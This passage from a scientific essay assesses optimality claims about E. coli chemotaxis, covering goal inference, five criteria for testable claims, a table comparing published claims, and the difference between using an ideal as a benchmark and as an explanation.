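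- The cell has no goal and follows a fixed rule.

All three accounts predict the same tumbles in every gradient, so recording more tracks cannot distinguish them. Scientists usually choose the simplest account in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens the program, so the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one. Accounts in which the goal is empty or just repeats the behaviour are among the simplest. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that made any chosen account short. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply.

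The account with a fixed rule and no goal correctly describes E. coli's mechanism. When biologists speak of the bacterium's objective, they mean what selection has favoured, and they can investigate that by comparing how well different bacteria reproduce. If cells that follow attractants leave more descendants, as Ni and colleagues found, the perverse account is wrong.

Even with such comparisons, a climbing efficiency of 0.66 could mean either that selection has imperfectly adapted the cell for fast climbing or that it has adapted the cell very well for a mixture of climbing and staying near the top. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how much each ability contributes to growth in the relevant environments. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar proposal for people, which treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computation in an ancestral environment, but judge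 it extremely difficult in practice.

### Five criteria and the main claims

These problems suggest that a testable optimality claim needs an objective based on evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Bai and colleagues set the objective themselves in their selection experiment. Experimenters who cannot do this can measure reproduction, or at least commit to an objective before they see the data.

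Researchers also have to measure the constraints independently; otherwise they can adjust an assumed cost to fit any result. The limit on climbing speed is strong in this respect, because Mattingly and colleagues calculated it without using the climbing speeds they compared it with.

The number of free parameters matters relative to the number of features they have to explain. Młynarski and colleagues used only examples in which the objective had fewer free parameters than there were parameters to predict. By this standard, Nakamura and Kobayashi's fit to a whole curve with two free parameters is a real test, but Andrews and colleagues' match of one cutoff to one gradient is not.

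A match supports one objective over another only if the two make different predictions. The comparison should include explanations other than selection for the task, such as by-products and chance. Researchers should also state which result would count against the claim and how large a discrepancy is too large. Otherwise, they can respond to a failed prediction by narrowing the claim instead of rejecting it, as when Nakamura and Kobayashi suggested that evolution had optimised only the network's structure.

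The table applies the five criteria to the main claims about chemotaxis.

| Claim | Objective and constraints | Left adjustable | Does a rival predict otherwise? | Result that would count against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors are dispersed (Berg and Purcell) | Accurate counting; known physics of diffusion | Nothing | Yes: amplification favours clusters | Clustered receptors | Failed |
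| Nearly every capture counts (Berg and Purcell) | Same | Nothing | Yes: sensing limited by internal noise or cost | Large loss before the motors | Failed: at most about 1/70 of the information reaches the kinase in very shallow gradients |
| Filter cutoff is optimal (Andrews and colleagues) | Accurate estimation; natural gradient unknown | Gradient steepness | Hardly: most cutoffs suit some gradient | A mismatch in the cell's natural gradient | Matches at an implausible 184 per millimetre |
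| Adaptation curve has the optimal shape (Nakamura and Kobayashi) | Inferring direction; assumed type of noise | Two numbers | Partly: simple linear feedback does, but enzyme feedback could give the same shape | A curve of another shape | Good match |
| Adaptation has the optimal rate (Nakamura and Kobayashi) | Same; tumbling measured separately | Little, but conversion from the fit is uncertain | Yes: noise in later stages favours a longer memory | A rate far from the optimum | About a sixth of the optimum, or less |
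| Tumble fraction is optimal (Strong and colleagues) | Fast climbing with perfect information; swimming measured | Choice among nearly equal thresholds | Hardly: many thresholds do almost as well | A fraction far outside 10 to 17 per cent | Matches at about 10 per cent |
| Pulse response guarantees the most uptake (Celani and Vergassola) | Best worst case; environments assumed | Range of environments | Hardly: other objectives also give two lobes | A response with one lobe | Reported match |
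| Climbing is as fast as information allows (Mattingly and colleagues) | Fast climbing; information and swimming measured | Nothing fitted to climbing speed | Yes: mixed objectives allow slower climbing | Efficiency clearly below 1 | 0.66 |
| Resources limit sensing equally (Govern and ten Wolde) | Accurate sensing of a constant concentration; rough protein numbers and rates | Uncertain time constants | Yes: noise in the kinase makes much of the CheY redundant | One resource in large excess | Rough agreement, but for the wrong noise |
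| Investment in motility follows its benefit (Ni and colleagues) | Reproductive advantage, measured | Overall scale | Yes: constant investment, or cuts when food is poor | No relation between investment and benefit | Investment rose with benefit |

The claims with the least room for adjustment include the clearest failures, while the matches for the filter cutoff and the pulse response depended on assumptions about the environment that nobody had checked. We would expect this if flexibility produced some of the agreement, but ten claims are too few to establish a pattern. The tumble fraction claim has almost no adjustable parameters but is still a weak test, because many different cells would pass it.

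Of the claims that succeeded, the one about motility investment best meets the criteria. The constant that converts reproductive advantage into protein is a free parameter, but fitting it could not make investment rise and fall with the advantage across several growth conditions. A cell that simply saved resources when food was poor would have shown the opposite trend.

The adaptation curve is harder to judge. Active CheA phosphorylates CheB, which may explain how the cell produces the steep part of the curve, but selection could still have favoured the curve because it improves inference. Alternatively, this feedback may exist for another reason, and the resemblance to a filter may be a by-product. Testing cells whose CheB cannot be phosphorylated could help to decide. These cells should have a flatter curve, and the filter theory implies that they will estimate their direction less accurately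 in steep gradients. If they climbed such gradients as fast as normal cells, the match in shape would have no demonstrated value to the cell.

### Yardsticks and explanations

An ideal can be useful without any claim about evolution. Comparing a heat engine's efficiency with the maximum that thermodynamics allows shows how much energy the engine wastes, whatever its designer intended. The physical limit on sensing can serve as a similar benchmark for bacteria. It follows from the diffusion of molecules, so it would apply equally to an artificial sensor.

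Measuring a cell against an optimum still requires choosing a task. The sensing ratio includes only the information that helps a cell climb a gradient, and other information might also matter to a cell that needed to stay near a peak. But the ratio is still a correct measurement for climbing, whether or not selection ever favoured climbing.

An ideal can serve as a benchmark for a cell's performance. Using it as an explanation adds the claim that the cell has a trait because the trait is best, or close to it. Berg and Purcell used their ideal in both ways. Their formula for the error in counting molecules was a benchmark, which later work refined. They also used near-optimality as an explanation, inferring from it where the receptors should be. That inference failed, but the formula remained a valid benchmark.

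Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes a strong and a weak use of optimality models in explanation. In the strong use, a biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on the outcome. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly represents the part selection played, and other influences may also have mattered. According to Potochnik, biologists seldom intend the strong use, so the value of optimality models does not depend on whether adaptationism is true.

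A cell can therefore fall short of an optimum without refuting the weak use, but supporters of that use still need evidence that selection acted in the direction the model describes. Orzack and Sober accept agreement with a predicted trend as evidence that selection was important, but require numerical agreement for a claim of optimality. Ni and colleagues' findings meet the first standard because investment in motility changes in the predicted direction.

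The two uses of an ideal are easy to confuse when a cell falls short of it. The low sensing ratio shows only that internal noise currently limits the cell's information. Mattingly and colleagues also drew a conclusion about evolution from it, but the ratio alone cannot show how the cell came to have that noise.

They suggest that if some individual cells or mutants come closer to the limit, then costs or competing objectives, rather than hard constraints, must keep the typical cell further from it. This overlooks the possibility that selection has not improved the sensor as far as it could. Młynarski and colleagues point out that harmful mutations can keep a population below its optimum, and that adaptation may still be under way. Selection for better sensing may also have been too weak, particularly in the steep gradients where laboratory strains migrated together.

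The growth comparisons proposed earlier could show that better sensing has a disadvantage or conflicts with another objective. But if a better-sensing mutant grew and performed as well as normal cells in every environment resembling the species' natural ones, the shortfall in normal cells' sensing would need a historical explanation. A theorist could still propose a disadvantage in some untested environment, but would then have to name the environment and predict how much worse the mutant would do there.
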